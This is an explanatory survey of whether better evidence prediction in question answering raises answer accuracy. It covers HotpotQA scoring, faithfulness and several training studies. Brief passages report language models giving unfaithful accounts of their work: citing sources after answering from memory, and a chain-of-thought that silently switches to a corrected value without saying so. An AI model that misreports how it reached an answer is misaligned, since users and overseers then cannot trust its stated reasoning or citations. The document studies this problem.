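# Does Better Evidence Prediction Improve Answer Accuracy in Question Answering?

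## Answers, supporting evidence and how each is scored

In question answering, a program receives a question in ordinary language and returns an answer, usually after reading one or more documents. Many programs also return grounds for the answer, which may be the sentences it came from, a citation, or a few lines of written reasoning. Identifying the passages or sentences that support an answer is called evidence prediction. Researchers score it separately from the answer, so they can ask whether a system that improves at evidence prediction also answers more questions correctly.

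Whether we should expect better evidence prediction to improve answers depends on the order in which a program works. If the program finds evidence first and takes its answer from it, finding better evidence should help. People use an encyclopedia this way, and someone who opens the wrong article will mostly get a wrong answer or none at all. But a program may also produce its evidence and answer side by side, or answer first and look for evidence afterwards. In those cases, there is no obvious reason why improving one should improve the other.

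### A question with marked evidence

*HOTPOTQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018) introduced a set of 112,779 questions about Wikipedia articles, for which a model must give both an answer and its supporting evidence. Yang and colleagues showed paid crowd workers two paragraphs on related subjects and asked them to write a multi-hop question, meaning one that requires reasoning over both paragraphs. The workers also marked the sentences that determine the answer, called the gold evidence. Models can train on this evidence as well as on the correct answers, and researchers can compare it with the sentences a model selects.

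In the dataset's "distractor" setting, a model receives ten shuffled paragraphs. Two are the gold paragraphs that the crowd worker saw. The other eight come from a search that matches word pairs in the question against Wikipedia, so they tend to look relevant. The model must return a short answer and a list of the sentences that support it. In a harder setting, it must also find the paragraphs among the openings of all Wikipedia articles.

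One question asks for the former band of the Mother Love Bone member who died just before the release of the album *Apple*. Its two gold paragraphs contain eight sentences in total.

| No. | Paragraph | Content of the sentence | Gold evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | *Return to Olympus* | This is the only album by the rock band Malfunkshun | yes |
| 2 | *Return to Olympus* | It came out after the band had split up and its singer Andrew Wood, later of Mother Love Bone, had died | yes |
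| 3 | *Return to Olympus* | Stone Gossard of Pearl Jam compiled the songs and released the album | no |
| 4 | Mother Love Bone | This was a rock band that formed in Seattle in 1987 | yes |
| 5 | Mother Love Bone | The band was active until 1990 | no |
| 6 | Mother Love Bone | Its frontman Andrew Wood helped to raise the Seattle music scene | yes |
| 7 | Mother Love Bone | Wood died days before the planned release of the band's debut album, *Apple* | yes |
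| 8 | Mother Love Bone | The album came out a few months later | no |

The question doesn't name the musician, but sentences 4, 6 and 7 identify him as Andrew Wood. Sentences 1 and 2 connect him with an earlier band. The answer is "Malfunkshun".

### Exact match, precision, recall and F1

The two usual answer scores go back to *SQuAD* (2016), an earlier set of questions about single paragraphs. Exact match is 1 if the predicted answer and the reference answer are the same string, and 0 otherwise, after a clean-up that removes punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the". F1 gives partial credit. It treats each answer as an unordered bag of words and combines two fractions:

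- precision *P* = shared words ÷ words in the predicted answer
- recall *R* = shared words ÷ words in the reference answer
- F1 = 2*PR* ÷ (*P* + *R*), or 0 if the answers share no words

The prediction "Malfunkshun" scores 1 on precision, recall, F1 and exact match. For "the band Malfunkshun", the clean-up leaves two words, one of which is in the reference, so precision is 1/2, recall is 1, F1 is 0.67 and exact match is 0. "Mother Love Bone" shares no word with the reference and scores 0 on all four. HotpotQA's scoring script, *hotpot evaluate v1*, gives no partial credit on questions whose answer is yes or no, so any other wording scores 0.

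The evidence scores use the same formulas with sentences in place of words. Suppose a model selects sentences 1, 2, 3 and 7. Three of its four choices are gold, so precision is 3/4. There are five gold sentences, so recall is 3/5, and F1 is again 0.67. Exact match is 0 because it requires all five gold sentences and no others. Evidence agreement is how closely the model's selection matches the annotators'. Yang and colleagues also combine the answer and evidence scores into a joint score, which is high only when both scores are high.

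Even people can't be expected to score 100 percent on these measures. When *SQuAD* scored one person's answers against other people's, exact match was 77.0 percent and F1 was 86.8 percent. The mismatches were mostly harmless differences, such as "monsoon trough" against "movement of the monsoon trough". *Quasar* (2017), another question-answering dataset, reports that its human testers lost credit for typing "0" where the reference answer was "zero". String comparison is still used. For example, *BOS Summary* (2026) reports exact match and F1 on QuAC, a dataset of questions asked in dialogues.

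Gold evidence is less reliable than gold answers. HotpotQA's crowd workers agreed less about supporting sentences than about answers, and Yang and colleagues suggest this is because choosing sentences is more subjective. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) also measured annotator agreement in *ERASER*, a collection of seven datasets with human-marked evidence. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about Wikipedia passages, individual annotators' markings matched the majority's with an average F1 of only 0.62. A model can therefore lose a good deal of evidence agreement by choosing sentences that another annotator would have accepted.

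### Three meanings of good evidence

The Malfunkshun question also shows a worse problem with agreement, which is that evidence can score high while leaving out the answer. If a model selects sentences 2, 4, 6 and 7, its F1 is 0.89, because all four are among the five gold sentences. But the name "Malfunkshun" occurs only in sentence 1, so a reader of this selection would learn that Andrew Wood had once sung in a band that broke up, but not which band. A model that selects only sentences 1, 2 and 7 gets a lower F1, 0.75, even though those three sentences are enough to answer the question. *F1 is Not Enough! Models and Evaluation Towards User-Centered Explainable Question Answering* (2020) found the same fault in the output of real HotpotQA systems, including a correct answer whose evidence earned half credit although it left out the sentence containing the answer.

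Readers need the stated evidence to support the answer, which means it must be enough to justify the answer. Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, give a simple test. A source *P* supports a statement *s* if an ordinary reader would accept the sentence "According to *P*, *s*". The test deliberately does not check whether *s* is true, so an encyclopedia article with a wrong date supports an answer that repeats that date. Rashkin and colleagues leave the quality of the source to other measures.

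Evidence is faithful if the model relied on it to reach the answer. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separate this from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, and argue that neither human judgement nor gold labels can measure faithfulness. A person can tell whether an explanation makes sense, but not whether the model worked that way. Gold labels record what a model should have used, so an accurate account of how it reached a wrong answer would score badly against them. This is a problem for HotpotQA, because Yang and colleagues proposed agreement with the gold sentences as a measure of how explainable a model is. DeYoung and colleagues also hold that agreement with gold evidence does not establish that the model relied on it. Researchers instead alter or delete the stated evidence and see whether the answer changes,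 though *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes the validation of faithfulness measures as an open problem.

The design of the original HotpotQA model helps explain the gap. One component labels each sentence as evidence or not, and another picks the answer out of the text. They share their lower layers and train together, but the answer component can still use sentences that the evidence component did not select. *F1 is Not Enough!* describes "silent facts" in models of this kind, which a model uses for its answer but leaves out of its evidence, and "unused facts", which appear in the evidence but do not affect the answer.

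Agreement, support and faithfulness can each hold while the other two fail. Suppose a model returns all five gold sentences but answers "Mother Love Bone", a band name it copied from the question. Agreement is perfect, but support fails because the sentences do not justify the answer, and faithfulness fails because the model did not use them to reach it.

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) describes a case in which a document supports an answer that the model did not get from it. A model receives some documents and a question about the capital of Germany. It answers "Berlin" from its parametric memory, the knowledge stored in its weights, and then cites a document that happens to name Berlin as the capital. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalization. If the annotators had marked a different document that also names Berlin,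 agreement with their annotation would also be zero.

Evidence can also be faithful without matching the gold evidence or supporting the answer. A model might answer "Pearl Jam" because that name occurs near a mention of Wood's death, and return sentence 3, where it found the name. Sentence 3 is not gold evidence and does not show that Wood ever played in Pearl Jam. Wallat and colleagues would not call this a faithful citation, since they require both support and a causal link between document and answer. Jacovi and Goldberg's definition does not require support, which makes it more useful for tracing where a wrong answer came from.

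### Four outcomes

If the answer and the evidence are each scored as either right or wrong, a response has four possible outcomes. The examples below count evidence as right when it matches the gold sentences.

| | Evidence right | Evidence wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer right | "Malfunkshun", with sentences 1, 2, 4, 6 and 7 | "Malfunkshun", with sentences 3 and 8 |
| Answer wrong | "Mother Love Bone", with sentences 1, 2, 4, 6 and 7 | "Pearl Jam", with sentence 3 |

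Two of the cells are mismatches. A right answer with wrong evidence suggests that the model did not rely on the evidence it reported. It may have used parametric memory, sentences that it did not report, or a shortcut, meaning a pattern in the data that gives the answer away without the intended reasoning. Sometimes the evidence is marked wrong because the annotators overlooked a valid sentence. A wrong answer with right evidence suggests that the model found the sentences but failed to combine them, or that the component that chose the answer did not use them.

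The number of cases in each cell depends heavily on what "right evidence" means. Under exact match, selecting sentences 1, 2 and 7 counts as wrong, even though they are enough to answer the question. If right evidence means evidence that supports the system's answer, a wrong answer will have right evidence mainly when the source itself is mistaken, which Wallat and colleagues mention as a possibility. If it means faithful evidence, a wrong answer with right evidence is a fairly good outcome for the user, who can see where the system went wrong. *F1 is Not Enough!* argues that such an explanation deserves credit for this reason, whereas F1 against the gold sentences may give it none. Two studies can therefore report quite different numbers of mismatches for the same system, even if both count correctly.

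### From selected sentences to written reasoning

A rationale is the grounds a model gives for its answer, and its usual form has changed since 2018. *Teach Me to Explain* (Wiegreffe and Marasović, 2021) reviewed 65 datasets of human explanations and divided them into highlights, which are pieces of the input text; free-text explanations, which people write in their own words; and structured explanations, which people write under constraints, such as a chain of separate facts. HotpotQA's marked sentences are highlights. A highlight is copied from the source, so it cannot misquote it, and a program can score it by counting its overlap with the text people marked. A written rationale can include outside knowledge, which some questions require, but it can also contain claims found in none of the documents.

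Current language models mostly write their answers. In retrieval-augmented generation, a system fetches documents and composes an answer from them, often with citations, and scoring has shifted from agreement towards support. The standard measure for the long cited reports of "deep research" systems is citation recall, which *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) defines as the fraction of claims that their cited sources support. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) used a language model as judge to check the citations of eleven leading commercial models. At least 94 percent of the links worked and over 80 percent led to a page on the right topic, but the pages supported only 39 to 77 percent of the claims, depending on the model. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and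 Callison-Burch, 2026) found that 3 to 13 percent of cited web addresses had probably never existed, an error that a model choosing among ten given paragraphs cannot make. Support also does not establish faithfulness, that is, whether the model used the passage it cites. In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) pasted four words of a model's answer into a passage that it had not cited, and on three Wikipedia-based datasets the model moved its citation there for 9 to 15 percent of the claims.

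Many models also write out intermediate steps before they answer, a practice known as chain-of-thought. The model can draw on these steps as it writes the rest, so better reasoning can directly improve the answer. The side-by-side components of the 2018 model had no such direct connection. But a model may not use the steps it has written. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that works out the longest side of a triangle as 16 when the true length is 13, then uses 13 to add up the perimeter without mentioning a correction.

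## How far a gain in evidence can raise the answer and joint scores

HotpotQA ranks systems by the F1 version of the joint score, so a system can climb the ranking by selecting better evidence, even if it answers no more questions correctly. Based on a rough estimate from published exact-match scores, raising the original HotpotQA model's exact-match evidence score by ten points would raise its answer accuracy by about one point.

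### The joint formulas

Yang and colleagues multiply the answer and evidence scores for each question:

- joint precision = answer precision × evidence precision
- joint recall = answer recall × evidence recall
- joint F1 = 2 × joint precision × joint recall ÷ (joint precision + joint recall), or 0 if both are 0
- joint exact match = answer exact match × evidence exact match

The scoring script, *hotpot_evaluate_v1.py*, does this for every question and then averages the results. Joint F1 can differ from the product of answer F1 and evidence F1. For example, if a model answers "the band Malfunkshun" and selects sentences 1, 2, 3 and 7, both F1 scores are 0.67 and their product is 0.44. But joint precision is 1/2 × 3/4 = 3/8 and joint recall is 1 × 3/5 = 3/5, so joint F1 is 0.46.

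Two other outputs for the same question show what the formulas reward.

| Output | Answer precision and recall | Evidence precision and recall | Joint precision and recall | Joint F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Malfunkshun", with sentences 4, 6 and 7 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 3/5 | 1 and 3/5 | 0.75 |
| "Mother Love Bone", with sentences 1, 2, 4, 6 and 7 | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 | 0 |

The output that scores 0.75 leaves sentence 1, which contains the answer, out of its evidence. *F1 is Not Enough!* objects to joint F1 partly because it rewards explanations like this one. The output that scores 0 has perfect evidence, from which a careful reader could work out the right answer. But its answer shares no words with the reference, so it gets an answer score of zero, and multiplying by that zero removes all credit for the evidence.

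### Accuracy with and without exact evidence

Yang and colleagues published these percentages for their 2018 model. Each row covers 7,405 questions.

| Setting | Questions | Answer EM | Evidence EM | Joint EM | Answer F1 | Evidence F1 | Joint F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distractor | development | 44.44 | 21.95 | 11.56 | 58.28 | 66.66 | 40.86 |
| Distractor | test | 45.46 | 22.24 | 12.04 | 58.99 | 66.62 | 41.37 |
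| All Wikipedia | development | 24.68 | 5.28 | 2.54 | 34.36 | 40.98 | 17.73 |
| All Wikipedia | test | 25.23 | 5.07 | 2.63 | 34.40 | 40.69 | 17.85 |

*EM = exact match.*

The paper does not say how often the model answered correctly when its evidence was exact, but simple arithmetic on the three exact-match scores gives the figure. Let *A* be answer accuracy and *s* the share of questions with exact evidence. Let *p*₁ be accuracy on the questions with exact evidence, and *p*₀ accuracy on the rest. Then

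*A* = *s* × *p*₁ + (1 − *s*) × *p*₀

Joint exact match is the share of questions on which both the evidence and the answer are right, which is *s* × *p*₁. For the development questions in the distractor setting, this gives

- *p*₁ = 11.56 ÷ 21.95 = 52.7 percent
- *p*₀ = (44.44 − 11.56) ÷ (100 − 21.95) = 42.1 percent

The model's answer accuracy was about 10.5 points higher when it had selected exactly the gold sentences. If training raised the share of questions with exact evidence by ten points, from 21.95 to 31.95 percent, while *p*₁ and *p*₀ stayed the same, accuracy would rise by a tenth of that gap, about one point, from 44.4 to 45.5 percent. Exact evidence on every question would raise it only to 52.7 percent.

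This estimate treats the whole gap as an effect of the evidence, which probably overstates that effect. A model tends to do well on both tasks when the question is easy, so *p*₁ would be higher than *p*₀ even if the evidence had no influence on the answer.

### What the separate scores leave open

This calculation requires the joint score, because the two separate scores only set limits on it. Joint exact match can't be higher than the lower of the two scores, 21.95 percent, or lower than the amount by which their sum exceeds 100 percent. Since 44.44 and 21.95 add up to only 66.39, the lower limit is 0.

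If right answers and exact evidence were independent, the joint score would be 44.44 percent of 21.95 percent, or about 9.75 percent. The reported score of 11.56 percent is less than two points higher.

Each possible joint score implies a different payoff from ten more points of exact evidence, again with *p*₁ and *p*₀ fixed.

| Joint exact match | *p*₁ | *p*₀ | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
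| 0 (lower limit) | 0 | 56.9 | −5.7 points |
| 9.75 (independence) | 44.4 | 44.4 | none |
| 11.56 (reported) | 52.7 | 42.1 | +1.1 points |
| 21.95 (upper limit) | 100 | 28.8 | +7.1 points |

A paper that gives only the two separate scores is compatible with every row of this table.

### Which questions get the better evidence

Converted into numbers of questions, the 2018 scores give approximately the following counts.

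| | Evidence exact | Evidence not exact |
|---|---|---|
| Answer right | 856 | 2,435 |
| Answer wrong | 769 | 3,345 |

If the model's evidence improves but its answers stay the same, joint exact match can rise only on the 2,435 questions with right answers but inexact evidence. Exact evidence on all of these would raise joint exact match from 11.56 to 44.44 percent without any new right answers. Exact evidence on the 3,345 questions where both were wrong would raise evidence exact match from 21.95 to about 67 percent but leave joint exact match unchanged. Joint F1 can also rise when evidence improves on questions where the answer shares only some words with the reference.

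In practice, a gain in evidence would probably include both questions the model already answered correctly and questions it got wrong. If ten points of new exact evidence were spread evenly over the questions that lacked it, and *p*₁ and *p*₀ stayed fixed, joint exact match would rise by about 5.3 points. About 4.2 of these would come from questions already answered correctly, and only 1.1 from new right answers.

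The joint score can rise while accuracy falls. Suppose a change to the model corrects the evidence on 400 questions with right answers, but makes the answers wrong on 200 other questions, where the evidence was not exact. Joint exact match rises from 11.6 to 17.0 percent, and accuracy falls from 44.4 to 41.7 percent. One of the models in *F1 is Not Enough!* shows this pattern on a smaller scale.

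*The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger case with a current language model. GPT-5 answered questions about 609 news articles, using passages supplied by a search program, and had to cite the numbered lines behind each answer. With 200 passages, it answered 76 percent of questions correctly and had a joint score of 22 percent. With only four, accuracy fell to 58 percent but the joint score rose to 34 percent. The test had just 50 questions, so these differences amount to nine answers and six joint successes.

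Banerjee and colleagues explain that citing is easier when there are fewer lines to choose from. The scoring probably helped too, because a gold fact that the search misses has no line number in the text GPT-5 receives, so the scorer can't require a citation to it. Four passages contained all the gold facts for only 14 percent of the questions, yet GPT-5 got credit for complete evidence on 38 percent, so some of the "complete" citations must have covered only part of the evidence.

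### The same calculation for people and newer systems

The small gap between *p*₁ and *p*₀ is not unique to the 2018 model. Yang and colleagues also scored crowd workers on 1,000 questions by comparing the answer and evidence given by each question's writer with those given by at least three other people.

*Bactrainus* (Barati, Ghafouri and Minaei-Bidgoli, 2025) tested newer systems on HotpotQA's development questions. In one, a single Llama 3.1 model produces both the evidence and the answer. In another, smaller Llama models select the evidence sentences, and a larger one answers from those sentences alone.

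Banerjee and colleagues provide a third comparison, using GLM-5.2, a language model with downloadable weights. For each of 200 questions, the model received every article that contained gold evidence, plus 20 others. Their evidence score is more lenient than HotpotQA's because the model must cite every gold line but may also cite others.

In the table below, the three scores are published percentages. The last three columns are calculations from them, not results that the papers report.

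| Who or what answered | Answer right | Evidence right | Both right | *p*₁ | *p*₀ | Effect of ten more points of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 model | 44.44 | 21.95 | 11.56 | 52.7 | 42.1 | +1.1 |
| Crowd workers | 83.60 | 61.50 | 52.30 | 85.0 | 81.3 | +0.4 |
| Bactrainus, single model | 71.24 | 63.42 | 47.93 | 75.6 | 63.7 | +1.2 |
| Bactrainus, separate models | 75.07 | 65.93 | 51.73 | 78.5 | 68.5 | +1.0 |
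| GLM-5.2 | 88.5 | 35.0 | 30.0 | 85.7 | 90.0 | −0.4 |

The crowd workers were almost as accurate when their evidence differed from the reference as when it was identical, so an exact match may matter little for answer accuracy. Their average evidence F1 was 90 percent, so most of the differences must have been small, and people who disagree about one sentence can still understand a passage equally well.

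Near misses also help to explain why the version of Bactrainus with separate models did not show a larger gap, even though its answering model sees only the selected sentences. Evidence F1 for this system was also about 90 percent, so a selection that failed the exact-match test often contained most of what the answering model needed.

Between the 2018 model and this version of Bactrainus, evidence exact match rose by 44 points and answer accuracy by 31. At the 2018 values of *p*₁ and *p*₀, the extra exact evidence accounts for only about 4.6 of the 31 points. Most of the rise came from higher answer accuracy both on questions with exact evidence and on those without, by roughly 26 points in each group. Better evidence may have contributed to that as well, since even an inexact selection removes most of the irrelevant text. The exact-match scores can't separate this effect from better reading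 by the answering model.

GLM-5.2 was slightly less accurate when the evidence was complete. With about 70 questions in one group and 130 in the other, the difference could easily be chance. But GPT-5, Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash were also less accurate with complete evidence on the 50-question version of this test, and the mix of questions may be the reason. Banerjee and colleagues found that right answers with incomplete citations were most common on questions that require an inference across articles. If these questions are easy to answer but hard to cite fully, they will raise *p*₀. The lower accuracy therefore doesn't show that complete evidence harms the answers.

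### When the estimate would be too low

The gap can be much larger if "evidence" means the text the model receives rather than the sentences it reports. In *The RAT*, von Däniken, Saaro and colleagues (2026) gave language models HotpotQA questions along with paragraphs from a search, and counted the search as successful only if it found all the relevant paragraphs. One search method succeeded on 20.7 percent of questions. Combined, the published figures imply that the model Gemma3 then answered about 59.5 percent of questions correctly after a successful search and 24.2 percent after a failed one, counting refusals to answer as wrong. At those rates, raising the search's success rate by ten points would add about 3.5 points of accuracy, over three times the estimate for the 2018 model.

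Even this gain depends on how the model uses the text. von Däniken and colleagues tested two other models with the same search results, and all three had an overall accuracy between 30 and 33 percent. The same calculation gives a gain of about 2.7 points for Apertus and 4.1 for Qwen3.5. Much of Qwen3.5's larger gain comes from fewer refusals, because it declined to answer 46 percent of questions after a failed search and only 4 percent after a successful one.

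All these estimates assume that *p*₁ and *p*₀ stay fixed as evidence improves, meaning that a question with newly exact evidence has the same chance of a right answer as the questions that already had it. That chance can vary a great deal. *XHotpotQA* (Barati, Ghafouri and Minaei-Bidgoli, 2026) translated HotpotQA's questions and paragraphs into a mixture of 24 languages. Models that received the gold sentences scored 12 to 24 points lower on answer F1 when the evidence was in a different script, although a model trained to select evidence lost less than two points. A model that gains exact evidence mainly on questions that are hard for it to read may therefore improve less than estimated.

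The other assumption is that evidence is either exact or not, so *s* does not reflect some of the most useful improvements. If a model that had selected sentences 4, 6 and 7 for the Malfunkshun question adds sentence 1, it has the name it needs, but its evidence is still not exact because sentence 2 is missing. The benefit would appear as a higher *p*₀, with no change in *s*. If a model instead drops an irrelevant sentence from an otherwise perfect selection, *s* rises even though the model has no new information about the answer.

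Without these assumptions, the range of possible gains is much wider. If ten points of new exact evidence all came from questions the 2018 model answered wrong, and those answers all became right, accuracy would also rise by ten points.

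## Training experiments: adding evidence labels to question-answering models

Between 2018 and 2024, researchers ran many experiments to measure how much evidence supervision helps. They trained the same model twice, once on correct answers alone and once on correct answers plus gold evidence, and compared the answers. In question answering over text, evidence supervision usually changed answer accuracy by less than three points, and sometimes lowered it, even when it doubled the evidence score.

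*Do Human Rationales Improve Machine Explanations?* (2019) cites earlier experiments, from 2007 and 2016, in which human rationales made text classifiers more accurate. But Carton, Kanoria and Tan wrote in *What to Learn, and How* (2021) that attempts to train on rationales had generally failed to improve accuracy significantly.

Most of these experiments used models far smaller than today's, such as Google's BERT from 2018. The models mark existing words or sentences as evidence and don't write explanations. Their scores are out of date, but the comparisons still help explain when evidence labels improve answers.

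### Two ways to connect evidence and answers

The original HotpotQA model has a shared encoder, meaning that its answer and evidence components work from the same numerical vectors for the text. For each sentence, the evidence component takes the vectors at its first and last positions and estimates the probability that the sentence is gold evidence. In general form, training reduces

total loss = answer loss + λ × evidence loss

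where λ sets the weight of the evidence labels.

In this design, the labels can affect the answers only through the shared layers. Learning to recognize gold sentences may change the vectors in ways that also make answers easier to find. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) describes a 2022 experiment in which this kind of training did worse than training a model's attention weights directly on human rationales. It suggests that the evidence component may not have learned enough from the rationales, or that the model may not have fully used what the shared layers learned when doing the main task.

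The other main design is select-then-predict, which *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* (2025) traces to a 2016 paper by Lei and colleagues. A selector gives each word a probability of belonging to the rationale and draws a selection from these probabilities. A predictor then answers from the selected words alone:

- selection = *g*(text)
- answer = *f*(text with the unselected words hidden)

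Without evidence labels, training rewards right answers and short selections. With evidence labels, agreement with the gold evidence replaces the reward for short selections.

Only select-then-predict forces the answer to depend on the selected text. Suppose a model leaves sentence 1 out of its evidence for the Malfunkshun question. A shared-encoder model can still answer "Malfunkshun" because its answer component receives sentence 1 anyway. A select-then-predict model can't copy the name from that sentence, because its predictor never receives it. We should therefore expect answer accuracy to rise and fall with selection quality more in select-then-predict models than in shared-encoder models.

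A model forced to rely on selected text can still rely on the wrong feature of it. *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (Liu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) shows that training a selector and predictor together can create a false link between the selected text and the answer. For example, a selector might pick a comma from every favourable film review and a full stop from every unfavourable one. The predictor could then learn to classify reviews by punctuation, which is unrelated to the reviewer's opinion. Barati and colleagues train the selecting and answering models in Bactrainus separately, each on its own targets, which makes such a link less likely to develop.

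### Small gains from a shared encoder

Yang and colleagues trained their HotpotQA model with and without evidence supervision. Evidence supervision raised answer F1 from 56.19 to 58.28 percent and exact match from 42.79 to 44.44 percent. The F1 gain was small, but it was larger than the loss from removing the self-attention layer (1.0 point) or 18,089 mostly single-hop training questions (1.1 points), both measured without evidence supervision. Yang and colleagues still call their way of using the labels "most likely suboptimal", because the model gained much more when it received only the gold sentences as input.

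Ho and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of the Underlying Reasoning Tasks in Multi-hop Question Answering*, ran a more detailed version of this experiment. Their model could learn from the usual gold sentences and from entity-level evidence, which consists of short facts such as (*Polish-Russian War*, director, Xawery Żuławski). They trained it on 2WikiMultiHopQA, a large multi-hop dataset with questions written from templates, and on a small subset of HotpotQA with 3,671 training questions. For the HotpotQA subset, the model received only the gold paragraphs.

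| Dataset | Training labels | Answer EM | Answer F1 | Sentence evidence EM | Entity evidence EM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | answers only | 72.03 | 77.87 | – | – |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | answers and sentences | 72.82 | 78.65 | 78.06 | – |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | answers and entities | 72.33 | 78.21 | – | 46.11 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | all three | 73.60 | 79.37 | 78.46 | 45.97 |
| HotpotQA, small | answers only | 52.89 | 66.43 | – | – |
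| HotpotQA, small | answers and sentences | 54.42 | 69.03 | 75.35 | – |
| HotpotQA, small | answers and entities | 54.74 | 69.08 | – | 6.54 |
| HotpotQA, small | all three | 54.74 | 69.44 | 75.14 | 6.43 |

*EM = exact match, in percent.*

On the small HotpotQA set, entity labels raised answer F1 by 2.65 points, although the model predicted the entity-level evidence exactly for only 6.5 percent of questions. This score was low partly because the model had to choose among 2,526 relation types, compared with 33 in 2WikiMultiHopQA. Its evidence F1 was about 31 percent, so it did learn some of the facts. Training on evidence can therefore improve answers even when the model predicts that evidence poorly. However, the gain in exact-match answers on the small set was only 17 of 917 questions, which could be partly chance. The gain on 2WikiMultiHopQA was smaller in percentage points but covered nearly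 200 of 12,576 questions.

### Fewer shortcuts, but no better with altered questions

In 2WikiMultiHopQA, many answers are in the first sentence of a paragraph, so a model can do well by favouring first sentences. Ho and colleagues tested for this shortcut by adding irrelevant sentences to the paragraphs in four ways. With one unrelated sentence added per paragraph, the answers-only model lost 13.4 percent of its exact-match score, and the model trained on all three tasks lost 8.9 percent. This increased the second model's lead from 1.6 points to about 4.7. The model with evidence training also lost less in the other three tests, though in one the difference was tiny.

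Most of this benefit came from comparison questions, such as which of two people was born first, where the first-sentence pattern is strongest. On the small HotpotQA set, where the pattern is weaker, evidence supervision reduced the loss in some tests and increased it in others.

The benefit disappeared when Ho and colleagues changed the questions instead of the paragraphs. They either reversed a comparison, such as asking who was born later instead of who was born first, or asked about a single step of a multi-hop question. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, the answers-only model fell from 72.03 to 37.09 percent exact match. The model with both kinds of evidence supervision fell further, from 73.60 to 34.19 percent. On 134 altered HotpotQA questions that crowd workers had checked, the answers-only model got 50 right and the model with evidence supervision got 42 right.

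One of these single-step questions asks who directed *Polish-Russian War*. The model correctly produced the fact that Xawery Żuławski directed the film, but answered with his father's name, "Andrzej Żuławski". Sharing an encoder doesn't make the answer component use the evidence the model produces. Ho and colleagues suggest that the format was also a problem, because the model had learned entity-level evidence by labelling relations between pairs of names rather than by answering questions.

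### When the predictor can't read the rest

Carton and colleagues tested whether evidence labels help a select-then-predict model that uses BERT for both the selector and the predictor. They used three datasets in which a model reads a text and judges a statement about it. In MultiRC, the statement is a question with a proposed answer, and the gold evidence is usually two to four sentences. FEVER contains claims to check against Wikipedia articles. E-SNLI contains pairs of short sentences, and the model decides whether one supports, contradicts or is neutral towards the other.

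| Dataset | Model | Accuracy | Evidence F1 | Evidence precision | Evidence recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiRC | BERT with the whole text | 68.1 | – | – | – |
| MultiRC | selector without evidence labels | 67.2 | 22.2 | 18.5 | 27.9 |
| MultiRC | selector with evidence labels | 67.0 | 46.5 | 41.5 | 52.9 |
| MultiRC | best variant | 71.2 | 57.1 | 44.9 | 78.4 |
| FEVER | BERT with the whole text | 90.2 | – | – | – |
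| FEVER | selector without evidence labels | 88.3 | 22.6 | 20.5 | 25.1 |
| FEVER | selector with evidence labels | 90.7 | 68.4 | 61.7 | 76.7 |
| FEVER | best variant | 91.5 | 81.2 | 83.5 | 79.1 |
| E-SNLI | BERT with the whole text | 89.7 | – | – | – |
| E-SNLI | selector without evidence labels | 88.9 | 40.6 | 28.2 | 72.6 |
| E-SNLI | selector with evidence labels | 87.8 | 58.7 | 47.7 | 76.0 |
| E-SNLI | best variant | 90.1 | 59.6 | 45.5 | 86.2 |

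On MultiRC, adding evidence labels raised evidence F1 from 22.2 to 46.5 percent, but accuracy went from 67.2 to 67.0 percent. Accuracy rose by 2.4 points on FEVER and fell by 1.1 points on E-SNLI. The MultiRC result is surprising because the predictor received only the selected text, so we might expect such a large improvement in selection to affect the answers.

When Carton and colleagues gave an ordinary BERT model only the human-marked evidence from MultiRC, its accuracy was 74 percent, compared with 68 percent when it read the whole text. They then introduced errors into the evidence to see which kind mattered most. Removing marked words at random, which lowers recall, eliminated the advantage over the whole text once about 40 percent of them were gone. Adding the same number of irrelevant words, which lowers precision, did much less harm.

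Recall matters more here because the predictor can ignore an extra sentence but can't recover a missing one. In one MultiRC example, the text says that Susan has five friends and that she phones them all to invite them to a party. The model must classify "5" as a right or wrong answer to how many people she called. A selector trained without evidence labels left out the number of friends, and the predictor rejected the answer. With the human-marked evidence, the same model accepted it.

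The corruption test suggests why the first set of MultiRC labels didn't help. The selector's recall was 52.9 percent, below the roughly 60 percent that BERT needed to benefit from hiding the rest of the text. But this threshold is only a rough guide. On FEVER, the same test indicated that a model would need recall above 90 percent, but the selector with evidence labels beat BERT even though its recall was only 76.7 percent. One possible reason is that Carton and colleagues ran the test on a BERT model trained on complete texts, whereas a predictor that trains alongside a selector can adapt to incomplete ones.

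Evidence marked by people can also be poor input for a model. BERT answered 26 percent of MultiRC questions wrong when given only the marked text, but it got 27 percent of those questions right when given the whole text. Carton and colleagues tried training the selector only on evidence that had led to a right answer, but this didn't raise accuracy on any of the three datasets. They suggest that the filtering left too little training data.

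E-SNLI's annotators knew the correct label and followed different instructions for each one, so the words they marked can reveal the label. A model trained on the marked text reached nearly 100 percent accuracy when the test text was also marked by annotators. A model that selects evidence has to choose words without access to the label, so it can't reproduce that advantage.

### What the best MultiRC model changed

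The best MultiRC variant reached 71.2 percent accuracy, 3.1 points above BERT with the whole text. Unlike the plain selector, it had a higher penalty for missing a marked word and selected whole sentences. Carton and colleagues also stopped hiding the unselected text from the predictor, and instead tagged each word to show whether it had been selected.

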